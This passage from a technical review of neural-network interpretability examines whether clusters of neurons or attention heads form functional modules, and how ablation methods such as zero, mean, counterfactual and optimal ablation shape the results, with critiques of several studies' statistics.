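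Han and colleagues argue that the category of language use combines several kinds of reasoning that the brain keeps separate. That could explain why tasks about use had little in common with each other, but not why tasks about form also had little in common. In Han and colleagues' own data, language was the domain most clearly separated from the others.

Differences in method may account for more of the conflict. Hanna and colleagues treated a whole feed-forward layer as one component. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so components as large as a layer would hide much of the separation. Hanna and colleagues also kept adding connections from their ranking until the circuit could do the task, while Han and colleagues took a fixed, very small share of the top-ranked neurons. In Han and colleagues' longer lists, which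 include more of what each task needs, the contrast between domains is weaker. The models also differed in size, and nobody has yet run both analyses on one model.

### Grammar sorted by attention heads

The same approach works within a single domain. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) groups 67 grammatical constructions by the attention heads they depend on. The constructions come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The students perform" and "The student perform". Linguists had already sorted the constructions into 13 broader phenomena, which the researchers could compare with their clusters.

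One study used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with 144 attention heads each. After adapting the models to pick the grammatical sentence, it estimated each head's average contribution to accuracy with different sets of other heads switched off. This gave each of the 67 grammatical constructions a row of 144 numbers, and k-means divided the rows into ten clusters.

Many clusters made linguistic sense. One contained constructions with words like "ever" and "any", which need a negative or similar context. Another, in RoBERTa, combined agreement between a noun and "this" or "these" with agreement between a verb and its subject. Linguists list these as separate phenomena, but both depend on telling singular from plural. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title, about seven other models. Six of the ten clusters had a recognisable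 counterpart between BERT and RoBERTa. But one BERT cluster contained 25 constructions from nine different phenomena, which looks more like a mix of unrelated constructions than a module.

Fekete and Bjerva then removed the ten most important heads for one construction and measured the loss on the others. In three of the six shared clusters, this harmed constructions in the same cluster significantly more than those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test is partly circular, because the algorithm had grouped constructions that needed the same heads, and removing those heads should harm them together. The ablations confirm that the estimated contributions are roughly right for those three clusters, but they are weaker evidence that the clusters are modules.

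The clusters also changed when the researchers ran k-means again from different random starting points. They measured the agreement as purity, the share of constructions that end up in the matching cluster:

| Clusters compared | Agreement with the original BERT clusters | Agreement with the original RoBERTa clusters |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on BERT | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| New runs on RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.77 |
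| Random clusters | 0.28 | 0.29 |

RoBERTa's clusters were fairly stable, but new runs on BERT matched the original BERT clusters no better than runs on a different model did. Fekete and Bjerva write that independent runs don't seem to differ significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a purity of 0.50. They suggest that RoBERTa separates the phenomena better because it was trained on ten times as much text.

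Shared wording could explain the groups here too, because the BLiMP sentences come from templates with a fixed vocabulary, and constructions from one phenomenon may share templates. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* includes a vocabulary control that would help. For each construction, the researchers made false violations by replacing a noun in the grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency. A component that responds as strongly to these swaps as to grammatical errors is not specific to grammar.

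Nonsense words provide another control because they keep a sentence's grammar but remove its usual content. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both real and nonsense words to compare rules that follow sentence structure with rules that follow only word order. For each type of rule, it ablates the 1 per cent of components with the largest effects. With nonsense words, ablating one set could harm performance on structural rules significantly more than ablating the other, a difference that is hard to attribute to familiar vocabulary. With Italian sentences, however, ablating the components for structural rules had about the same effect as ablating randomly chosen components.

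Ablating features linked to grammatical errors can affect a model more than ablating random features, even when the effect is not specific to those errors. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes a search for internal features that detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating the selected features made models rate ungrammatical sentences as more likely, and the effect was larger than with random features. But the ablations often changed the ratings of grammatical sentences by about as much. The paper concludes that the models contain information about grammatical errors, but that ablating these features does not cleanly separate it from the general representation of a sentence.

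## Groups found from wiring or activity and then tested by ablation

Fekete and Bjerva formed their clusters from estimates of what ablation would do, so ablating the clusters mostly tested those estimates. The task clusters that Han and colleagues built from important neurons have a similar limitation. A researcher can avoid it by first grouping the components by their connections, or by when they are active, and then ablating the groups. The results can then contradict the grouping, and may well do so, given how little overlap Lange and colleagues found between the two kinds of grouping.

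The two kinds of evidence are still only partly independent, because they come from the same network. For example, a neuron with large weights has more influence on where the cluster boundaries fall, and silencing it also tends to do more harm.

Ablating many components usually does more harm than ablating a few, so the loss from ablating a cluster means little by itself. Researchers compare it with a size-matched control, a random set of as many components as the cluster, which they ablate in the same way. They usually draw several such sets and report how many standard deviations separate the cluster from them:

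z = (loss from the cluster − average loss from the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

Alternatively, researchers count how many controls did less harm than the cluster. If the cluster were another random set, it would do more harm than all n controls with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 1 in 6 with five controls, 1 in 20 with 19, and 1 in 101 with 100.

### Clusters of strongly connected neurons

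In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) clustered the neurons of small image classifiers using only the weights. They used each weight's absolute value as the strength of the link between two neurons, then applied spectral clustering.

They then ablated the clusters of one network, which had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and recognised types of clothing. They had trained it with dropout and removed 90 per cent of its weights. Each of its ten clusters could extend through several layers, so they silenced one layer's share of a cluster at a time, 24 pieces in all. They called a piece important if it made up at least 5 per cent of its layer, if losing it cost more than one percentage point of accuracy, and if it did more harm than all of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Nine pieces met all three conditions:

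| Layer | Cluster | Share of the layer's neurons | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss from random sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 5.52 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 18.70 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 10.24 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 46% | 3.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 53% | 4.33 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 23% | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 41% | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 9 | 16% | 1.36 | 0.19 |

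(A negative value means that accuracy rose slightly.)

Removing each of another five clusters did more harm than removing any of its controls, but the drop was less than a point. Six clusters were too small to count, and four did not stand out. If the clusters had been random sets, fewer than one of the 24 should have done more harm than all its controls, so chance can't explain the result.

The clusters also can't have beaten the controls just by containing the best neurons. The four important clusters in layer 1 hold 94 per cent of that layer's neurons, and they can't all be better than average. But removing any one of them did at least nine times as much harm as removing random sets of the same size. The harm must have depended on which neurons were removed together.

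Two explanations remain. The neurons in a cluster may do a job together, which would make the cluster a module, or they may be near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues found that dropout encourages such copies. Near-copies have similar weights, so spectral clustering tends to group them. Removing the cluster then removes every copy, while removing a random quarter of the layer leaves most of them in place. Dropout also trains a network to work with random neurons missing, which makes random sets a very weak control and presumably explains why losing a random half of layer 3 did no harm.

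The clusters were also strongly connected to one another. In ten clothing networks trained this way, about 65 per cent of a typical cluster's connection strength led out of the cluster, compared with 73 per cent after the researchers shuffled the weights. Filan and colleagues describe their trained networks as still rather monolithic.

Filan and colleagues also ablated important pieces in pairs to find out which pass information to which. Ablating cluster 2's piece of layer 2 lowers performance by 3.5 points on its own, but by only 0.2 points more when cluster 5's piece of layer 1 has already been ablated. They would conclude that the later piece gets its information from the earlier one.

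That inference is less secure where it depends on the controls. Once cluster 2's piece of layer 3 was gone, removing its piece of layer 4 lowered performance by nearly 20 more points, seven times as much as removing that piece alone. Filan and colleagues nevertheless counted the layer 4 piece as no longer important, because at least one of 50 random sets of neurons from layer 4 did as much harm. A size-matched control tests whether it matters which neurons are removed, and in an already damaged network the choice can make no difference even when the loss is very large.

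### The typical cluster and the exceptional one

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested many more networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, one of two papers that replaced this study. They ablated clusters in five kinds of image classifier, from small ones for handwritten digits to large ones for photographs. They grouped neurons by their weights and, separately, by how closely their activity rose and fell together. They used each method both across the whole network and layer by layer, which gave 20 combinations. As controls for each piece of a cluster, they used 19 random sets of neurons from the same layer.

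The first of their two scores ranks each piece against 19 controls by how much harm its ablation does. A piece that does more harm than all the controls gets p = 0.025, and one that does less harm than all of them gets p = 0.975. The score is the average of −ln p over all the pieces, and random groups would average 0.98. All 20 combinations scored higher, from 1.10 to 2.54.

The second score uses the size of the loss. If x is the loss from ablating a piece and μ is the average loss from ablating its controls, the score is the average of 2x/(x + μ), which equals 1 when ablating a piece does as much harm as ablating a typical control. The score was below 1 in 13 of the 20 combinations. In one kind of network clustered by weights it was 0.68, about the score if ablating each piece did half as much harm as ablating its controls.

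Both results can hold at once. Suppose removing a random control set always lowers performance by 2 points, while removing a cluster lowers it by 6 points for three of the clusters and 0.5 points for the other seven. The rank score is 1.12, above chance, because three clusters did more harm than every control. The size score is 0.73 because most clusters did less harm than a random set. Hod and colleagues count this pattern as a success, since their aim was to find groups worth a closer look. That is reasonable for screening, but a cluster in the wiring can't be assumed to be a module. In most of these networks, removing a cluster picked at random would probably have done less harm than removing an arbitrary set of neurons.

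The important clusters also showed little sign of specialising in particular kinds of image. For each cluster and random set, Hod and colleagues subtracted the smallest loss on any class from the largest. A cluster that served to recognise dogs should show a wide gap. On average, the gap was narrower for the clusters than for random sets in all 20 combinations. Weaker damage alone doesn't explain this, because in VGG-16, a large network for photographs, the clusters did more harm overall than random sets and spread it more evenly over the classes.

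A cluster could still do something that many classes depend on, such as detect a texture. To test for this, the researchers generated an image for each cluster and each random set of neurons, designed to excite the group as strongly as possible. The images generally excited the clusters more than the random sets, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related features. This result is nearly guaranteed for clusters formed from joint activity, because neurons that are active together are easy to excite together. The result for clusters formed from weights is more informative, though the effect was weaker in several networks.

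To test the effect of near-copies, Hod and colleagues retrained one kind of network without dropout or the penalty on large weights, which should leave fewer copies, and repeated the ablations. The rank score rose for clusters based on activity (from 1.40 to 1.48 across the whole network, and from 1.56 to 1.76 layer by layer). It fell for clusters based on weights (from 1.50 to 1.27, and from 1.15 to 0.94, slightly below chance). The researchers conclude that copies aren't the only cause of their results, and the scores for activity-based clusters support this. The lower scores for weight-based clusters suggest that copies may account for a good part of what clustering by weights had found in that network.

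### Two early studies of activity

The best-known early test of activity clusters came from neuroscience. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to animals. They measured how much each unit's activity varied between the conditions of each task, then clustered the units by these 20 numbers. Ablating a cluster mainly harmed performance on the tasks in which its units' activity had varied most. The clustering did not guarantee this result, because a unit's activity can vary without influencing the output.

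*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs and colleagues, 2022) is often cited alongside studies that ablate groups found from wiring or activity, but it doesn't test such groups, because Dobs and colleagues chose their units by ablation. They trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, then ranked its units by how much the error on each task rose without them. They reported a double dissociation between the two sets of units chosen this way, which shows that the units that matter most for faces are largely not those that matter most for objects.

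### Attention heads that focus on the same texts

Xu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied the reverse design to language models. Xu first measured how sharply each attention head focused in each of 2,000 texts, as the largest share of its attention on any one position. Xu then gave each head a plus for the half of the texts in which it focused most sharply and a minus for the rest.

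Next, Xu estimated how well each head's sign predicts every other head's sign after accounting for the remaining heads. This is similar to the partial correlations that Gheorghe and Hart used for genes. Xu then grouped the heads by spectral clustering on the absolute values of these estimates.

Xu chose the groups without ablation, but not entirely neutrally. In earlier work, Xu had labelled many heads by where they direct their attention, for example to the previous word. Xu used these labels to choose the number of clusters and to pick one cluster per test, favouring clusters with uniform labels and strong internal links. Xu therefore tested the most promising group in each model, whereas Hod and colleagues tested nearly every group they found.

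Xu set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are "dense", meaning that all their parts process every word. Xu tested them on ordinary text and on made-up sequences whose correct continuation repeats an earlier pattern. The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 64 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes to processing each word. The table shows the change in loss, which rises as a model's predictions get worse.

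| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random sets (mean ± standard deviation) | z | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, made-up | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 | Pass |
| Pythia, made-up | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 | Weak pass |
| OLMo, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | Pass |
| Pythia, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 | Pass |
| OLMoE, ordinary | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 | Fail |

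All five heads in the first test's group are in the first layer, and removing them did slightly more harm than removing all 16 heads in that layer. Xu infers that the five account for essentially everything the layer contributes to the task. But OLMo could barely do the task even with the group intact. It gave the right continuation for 20 of the 2,000 sequences, and for 5 without the group.

By contrast, the weak pass has 25 heads of several types, spread over seven layers. They make up 45 per cent of the heads in those layers but account for 72 per cent of the harm from removing every head there. Even so, Xu doesn't consider the group a circuit in the usual sense.

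### Thirty-six standard deviations

Xu warns against reading the z of 36 as overwhelming evidence. Ablating the group raised the loss by 1.44 in that test, less than the 1.85 in the first test. The z was so high because the controls varied very little. All five random sets lowered the loss by between 0.07 and 0.18, with a standard deviation of only 0.043, and the group was 1.56 away from their average, which is 36 standard deviations. If the controls had varied as much as those in the first test, the same distance would have been 2.3 standard deviations.

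Five values are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if the losses from random sets follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to nearly 3 times the measured one. If we compare only ranks, the group caused a larger loss than all five random sets, which a sixth random set would also do one time in six.

Another doubt is whether the controls came from comparable layers. For the made-up sequences, Xu drew them from the same layers as the group. For ordinary text, Xu describes them only as random sets of the same size, and the general procedure draws heads from anywhere outside the group. OLMo has 16 layers, and this group lies entirely in the first two, so a random set of ten would contain about one head from those layers. Heads in the first two layers may matter more than later ones, regardless of which are removed. Filan and colleagues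 and Hod and colleagues ruled out this possibility in their own tests by matching controls by layer as well as size.

The group clearly matters to OLMo's performance. Without it, the share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent. The test doesn't show whether these ten heads matter more than ten others in the same two layers. Ablating 20 or 30 control groups of ten heads from those layers would probably settle that.

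Pythia's result on ordinary text depends on the measure. The loss hardly changed, but the logit of the correct next word (the model's raw score for it) fell by 3, 52.5 standard deviations more than with random sets. Xu recommends the logit as the main measure and suggests that later layers partly repaired the damage.

The heads have a real effect, but the figure of 52.5 greatly exaggerates it. A model turns its scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so lowering every score by 3 changes no prediction. The loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, rose by only 0.05, so the scores of the competing words must have fallen by nearly as much as the score of the correct one. Accuracy, a safer measure here, fell from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, a drop 9.9 standard deviations larger than with random sets.

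### A group whose removal helped

In the mixture-of-experts model, clustering the heads on ordinary text produced groups that matched Xu's labels about as well as chance would (an adjusted Rand index of 0.006). Xu suspected that the heads work together differently depending on which experts the router chooses, so pooling all the texts blurs the pattern. Sorting the texts into four sets by routing and clustering the heads within each set raised the index to 0.191 in one set of 637 texts.

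Smaller sets give noisier results, and taking the best of four favours high values. To check whether these effects could explain the figure, Xu split the texts at random into four sets ten times and recorded the best index each time. The average was 0.085 and the highest was 0.151. The real value was 3 standard deviations above the average, so the structure was unlikely to be an accident of the splitting.

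Ablation then contradicted the grouping. When Xu removed a group of 22 heads chosen from this set of texts, the model's loss fell by 0.65 on the texts where the group had appeared and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, but much less. If the 22 heads had jointly carried out a function for that kind of text, removing them should have raised the loss there and changed it little elsewhere.

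On the group's own texts, the logit of the correct word fell by 1.52, which counts as damage by Xu's criteria, although Xu says that none of the three measures showed any. Xu's conclusion still holds, because the average log-probability of the correct word rose and accuracy changed no more than with random sets. Xu calls the group the best available rather than a clean example, because only two of its 22 heads had a clear label. Sorting the texts differently might produce a group that passes. Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model, so the contrast with dense models may not be general.

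Within each dense model, the groups of heads found on made-up sequences had little in common with those found on ordinary text (adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15). Groups can therefore pass the ablation test and still reflect only one of several ways to divide the same heads, depending on the input.

Xu also looked at earlier stages of training and found that a head's attention pattern and its usefulness can appear in either order. Some heads in the finished OLMo attend mainly to the first word of a text. Early in training they showed no such preference, yet removing them already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In Pythia, heads that attend to the previous word already had a sharp pattern at an early stage when removing them lowered the loss. The Pythia result suggests that the pattern is not just a slow or insensitive sign of the function,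 since such a sign should always appear after the function does.

### Modules that nobody ablated

Some researchers stop before the ablation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules according to how active they were on 7,000 texts. Their algorithm groups the neurons and the texts at the same time, so that each module consists of a set of neurons and the set of texts that activates them most. It alternates between moving neurons and moving texts, each time choosing the move that most raises this score:

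score = average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module × balance

The second factor, balance, is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Without this factor, the algorithm tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones. Two modules of size 100 have a balance of 100, while modules of size 190 and 10 have a balance of 19.

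Yu and colleagues did not ablate their modules. Part of their evidence is a chart showing that each module's neurons are much more active on that module's texts than on the others. But the algorithm searches for exactly this pattern and would find a weaker version of it in random numbers. Their algorithm also scored higher than other clustering algorithms, but it was built to maximise that score and the others were not, so the comparison adds little evidence for the modules.

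A better test used 1,400 new texts. Yu and colleagues averaged each module's activity over each text and trained a simple classifier to predict from these averages which of seven categories the text belonged to, such as coding, mathematics or translation. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for the best of the other algorithms and 14 per cent for guessing. The modules carry information about the subject of a text, but that doesn't establish what they do, as with the brightness-tracking transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip.

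The names of the modules need similar caution. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that most activated each module and asked what they had in common. In one division into five modules, the answers included competitive programming, creative writing, short direct queries, and text in languages other than English. The last two describe what a text looks like and may not correspond to anything the model does. To check a name such as "programming", one could ablate that module and, separately, a random set of neurons from the same layers, then compare how each ablation affects programming and translation.

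Groups from different methods can at least be compared with one another. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compares neurons selected as important for particular tasks, in an image model and in the language model Mistral 7B, with clusters from a method that divides a layer into experts. The two groupings matched more closely in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Some of the pattern was already present in models with random weights, as it was in the networks of Lange and colleagues.

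### Networks trained to be modular

If ordinary training leaves most of a cluster's connections leading elsewhere, changing the training can reduce them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, added a penalty for connections between clusters, so the network learned its task with clusters that barely interact. They report that the resulting networks used smaller and more separate circuits. As with Neural Sculpting, the method produces a different network from the one ordinary training would produce. Because the penalty forces the wiring to be separate, that separation is not evidence that the clusters have separate functions.

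Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether dividing a network's wiring makes its parts specialise. They built networks from two sub-networks, gave each its own input, and controlled how many connections ran between them. Even a strong division in the wiring did not generally make the sub-networks specialise, by any of several measures. Specialisation appeared only when the two inputs could vary separately in a meaningful way, and it was more likely when neurons and connections were scarce. It also changed over time as information passed between the sub-networks, so one that at first dealt only with its own input could respond to both a few steps later.

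## How the choice of ablation changes the groups

Researchers can overwrite an artificial neuron's activation with any number. Xu set attention heads to zero, while Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting problem. This choice can determine which group a component joins, as with the logic gate in Chater and Ganis's circuit.

### Five replacements

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x. These are the main options for replacing it:

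| Method | Replacement for a(x) | What the network loses | What may add damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything about x, plus the component's usual level | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean ablation | The average activation over many inputs | Everything about x | The average may be a value the component rarely takes |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), for a random other input x′ | Everything about x | The value carries information about x′ |
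| Counterfactual ablation | a(x*), for a contrasting input x* | Only what differs between x and x* | The value favours the wrong answer |
| Optimal ablation | The constant c that does the least harm | Everything about x | As little as any constant allows |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method. If M(x) is the intact network's output and M(x, c) is its output with the component fixed at c, they choose

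c = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(x, c), M(x)) over the task's inputs

where L measures how far the two outputs differ. No formula gives c directly, so they start from the average activation and adjust it step by step, much as in training.

They divide the harm from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing*, the insertion of false information. Suppose a network relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart. Without that information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, which measures what the component contributed. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the network becomes certain of the wrong answer, and its infinite loss overstates the component's contribution.

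Zero, mean and resample ablation never do less harm on average than optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm. Their replacements are either fixed constants or constants drawn at random without regard to the input x, and a random draw can't do less harm on average than the best constant. Counterfactual ablation is an exception because its replacement depends on x and may preserve useful information.

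Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the contrasting inputs, they replaced the names with random other names. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers in turn:

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation harm as a share of this method's harm (median) |
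|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Resample | 0.83 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.83 | 33% |
| Optimal | 0.91 | 100% |

For a typical component, a better constant than zero would have avoided about nine-tenths of the harm from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute this excess harm to spoofing. The correlations matter more for grouping, because a method that exaggerated every loss equally would leave the groups unchanged. The correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is 0.59, so they disagree considerably about which components matter. But these results come from a single task, equivalent to one column of a failure table. Counterfactual ablation is also not known to be the correct standard for judging the other methods.

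### Grouping neurons by their usual level

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's activation into two parts:

a(x) = average + variation with x

Zero ablation removes both a neuron's average activation and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For example, a neuron might stay near 10 on every input and move up or down by 0.1 depending on the right answer. Later layers adapted during training to receiving about 10 from it, so setting it to zero may harm every task. Setting it to its average removes only the small signal about the right answer.

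Suppose a network has four such neurons. Two average 10 and two average 0, and in each pair one neuron carries a signal for task 1 and the other for task 2. Losing a signal lowers performance on its own task by 5 points, while losing a constant of 10 lowers performance on both tasks by 20 points.

| Neuron | Average activation | Signal for | Losses under zero ablation (task 1, task 2) | Losses under mean ablation (task 1, task 2) |
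|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-1 | 10 | Task 1 | 25, 20 | 5, 0 |
| High-2 | 10 | Task 2 | 20, 25 | 0, 5 |
| Low-1 | 0 | Task 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Low-2 | 0 | Task 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

Under mean ablation, the neurons for each task have identical profiles. Under zero ablation, Euclidean distance pairs High-1 with High-2 and Low-1 with Low-2, so the clusters reflect the neurons' average activations rather than their tasks. Cosine similarity also matches High-1 with High-2 (0.98) more closely than with Low-1 (0.78).

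Correlation would recover the right pairs here, because the extra harm is the same on both tasks. But a constant rarely matters equally to every task. If losing it lowered the score by 20 points on task 1 and 35 on task 2, ablating High-1 would lower the scores by 25 and 35 points, and correlation would pair High-1 with Low-2, which serves the other task.

Mean ablation has a related problem, because its result depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on every arithmetic problem and 0 on all other text. Its mean over arithmetic problems is 10, so replacing its activation with that mean changes nothing on those problems, and the neuron seems useless for arithmetic. If the mean is taken over general text instead, it is close to 0, and the same neuron may seem essential. Optimal ablation can hide such a neuron in the same way if it is fitted separately to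 each task.

Even a task's own average can reveal information. Researchers usually compute a separate average for each position in the text, so if only one sentence is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson noticed this and pooled the later positions to avoid it.

Li and Janson point out that zero ablation works best on networks trained with dropout, because these networks have learned to treat a zero as a missing component. But dropout also creates redundancy, which complicated the cluster ablations by Filan and colleagues.

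### The most common value

An average can also be a value that a neuron almost never takes. If a neuron is at −1 on half of all inputs and at +1 on the other half, its average is 0. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) therefore proposed *peak ablation*, which sets the neuron to its most common value, found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. Here, peak ablation would pick either −1 or +1. Both are normal values, but either one would give later layers the signal for one particular kind of input.

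They tested the method on neurons in the attention heads of three language models and one image model (ViT). The table shows percentage accuracy after they ablated a random half of these neurons. For resampling, it shows the best of the versions they tried.

| Method | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
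| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did slightly less harm than mean or zero ablation in the language models and made no clear difference in the image model. But RoBERTa did worse under peak ablation than under the other two when 90 per cent of its neurons were ablated. Resampling did far more harm in most cases, but its replacement values came from random characters, random words, machine-generated text or random pixels, which is harsher than taking them from another ordinary input.

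The three constants gave similar results mainly because most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so their average, their peak and zero nearly coincide. Pochinkov and colleagues also found a minority that do not, and zero ablation could put these in the wrong group. An average over a random half of all the neurons reveals little about this minority, because it measures total damage rather than which tasks suffer when a particular neuron is removed.

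### Three methods on one set of neurons

Han and colleagues made a more relevant comparison. They avoided zeros in their main study because a zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range and cause harm unrelated to the neuron's function. As a check, they repeated their ablations on Qwen2.5-32B using all three common methods. Each cell shows the average loss on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points, followed in brackets by the loss on tasks in other domains:

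| Domain whose neurons they ablated | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Counterfactual ablation caused much larger losses than the other methods, which the researchers attribute to feeding the model values that favour the wrong answer. But losses within a domain exceeded losses in other domains under every method, so the separation between domains is not an artefact of those values.

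The details vary more with the ablation method. Formal reasoning declined the most under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language declined the most under zero ablation. The evidence for a social module also varies. Under counterfactual ablation, scores on social tasks fell 5.6 points without the social neurons and 3.3 points without the neurons of other domains, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.066). Under mean ablation, the scores fell only 1.9 and 1.0 points, but the difference was highly significant.

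The comparison does not show whether the three methods would have found the same neurons, because Han and colleagues chose the neurons once, by attribution patching, and then ablated that one set in three ways. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a counterfactual ablation, so a neuron whose activation stays near 10 on both versions of a problem gets a score near zero and is not selected. The model might contain many such neurons whose removal would harm all four domains, and this test would have missed them.

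Counterfactual ablation, by design, misses neurons that have the same activation on both prompts. A neuron that detects arithmetic problems, for example, has the same activation on 86 + 15 and on 86 + 16, so swapping the two values has no effect, even if the model needs the neuron for every sum. The method isolates whatever distinguishes one answer from another, which may make domains look more separate than they are. A stronger test would rank the neurons separately under each ablation method and then cluster the tasks again.

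Counterfactual ablation also requires a suitable contrasting input. Han and colleagues discarded pairs of problems that the model split into different numbers of word pieces, because their activations would not line up. In their rubber band demonstration, they set the neurons to zero instead, presumably because a freely written answer has no contrasting version to take activations from.

### Later comparisons

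Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a similar check on five models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. They found a circuit for each of six tasks, including two-digit addition and school science questions, then ablated each circuit and measured the accuracy lost on all six tasks. Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and at 0.86 for circuits made of neurons. This is good evidence that the two methods agree on how much harm is done by removing a given set of components. But Li and Subramani also chose each set beforehand, using estimates based on contrasting inputs, so their result has the same limitation.

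*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a narrower check. It divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, each within one layer, and tests how well the model recalls facts. The first feed-forward layer ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and exchanging activations between inputs, although the size of the effects depended on the method. The methods could still disagree widely about the other 23 groups, which would affect a clustering because it uses the results for all 24.

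*Thinking Sparks!* reports that, in preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore relies on zero ablation and interprets the losses only as evidence that the model needs the heads, which is a reasonable limit on the claim. However, clearer differences between groups are not by themselves a reason to trust zero ablation more. In the four-neuron example, zero ablation separates the high neurons from the low ones very clearly, but for a reason unrelated to either task.

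The same doubt applies to Xu's tests, which set the outputs of whole groups of heads to zero. Repeating the tests with each head's output set to its average instead would show how much of the harm came from losing the information in the heads and how much from losing their constant contribution.

### Neurons, heads, layers and directions

The size of the ablated unit can change the result more than the value that replaces it. Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. With zero ablation, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and feed-forward layers, and 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. Using averages instead of zeros raised these figures only to 1.6 and 36.1. So the same tasks in the same models appear to share all their machinery when the units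 are heads and layers, but to be largely separate when the units are neurons.

The amount of damage may explain part of this contrast. Each circuit was drawn from the top 10 per cent of units for each question. In the smaller of the two scales for Gemma 2 2B, which counts only 234 heads and layers, that is 23 units. Feed-forward layers make up over 90 per cent of the circuit, and the model has only 26 of them. Ablating any task's circuit therefore removes most of these layers, which would probably ruin performance on every task.

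Smaller units have a different drawback, which is that the ones that matter vary more from one question to the next. Li and Subramani counted a unit as part of a task's circuit if it was among the most important for at least half of the questions. For a typical model and task, this circuit covered 88.6 per cent of the heads and layers that mattered for a single question, but only 3.9 per cent of the neurons. If a failure table averages losses over a whole task, a neuron's row may therefore describe few of the questions well.

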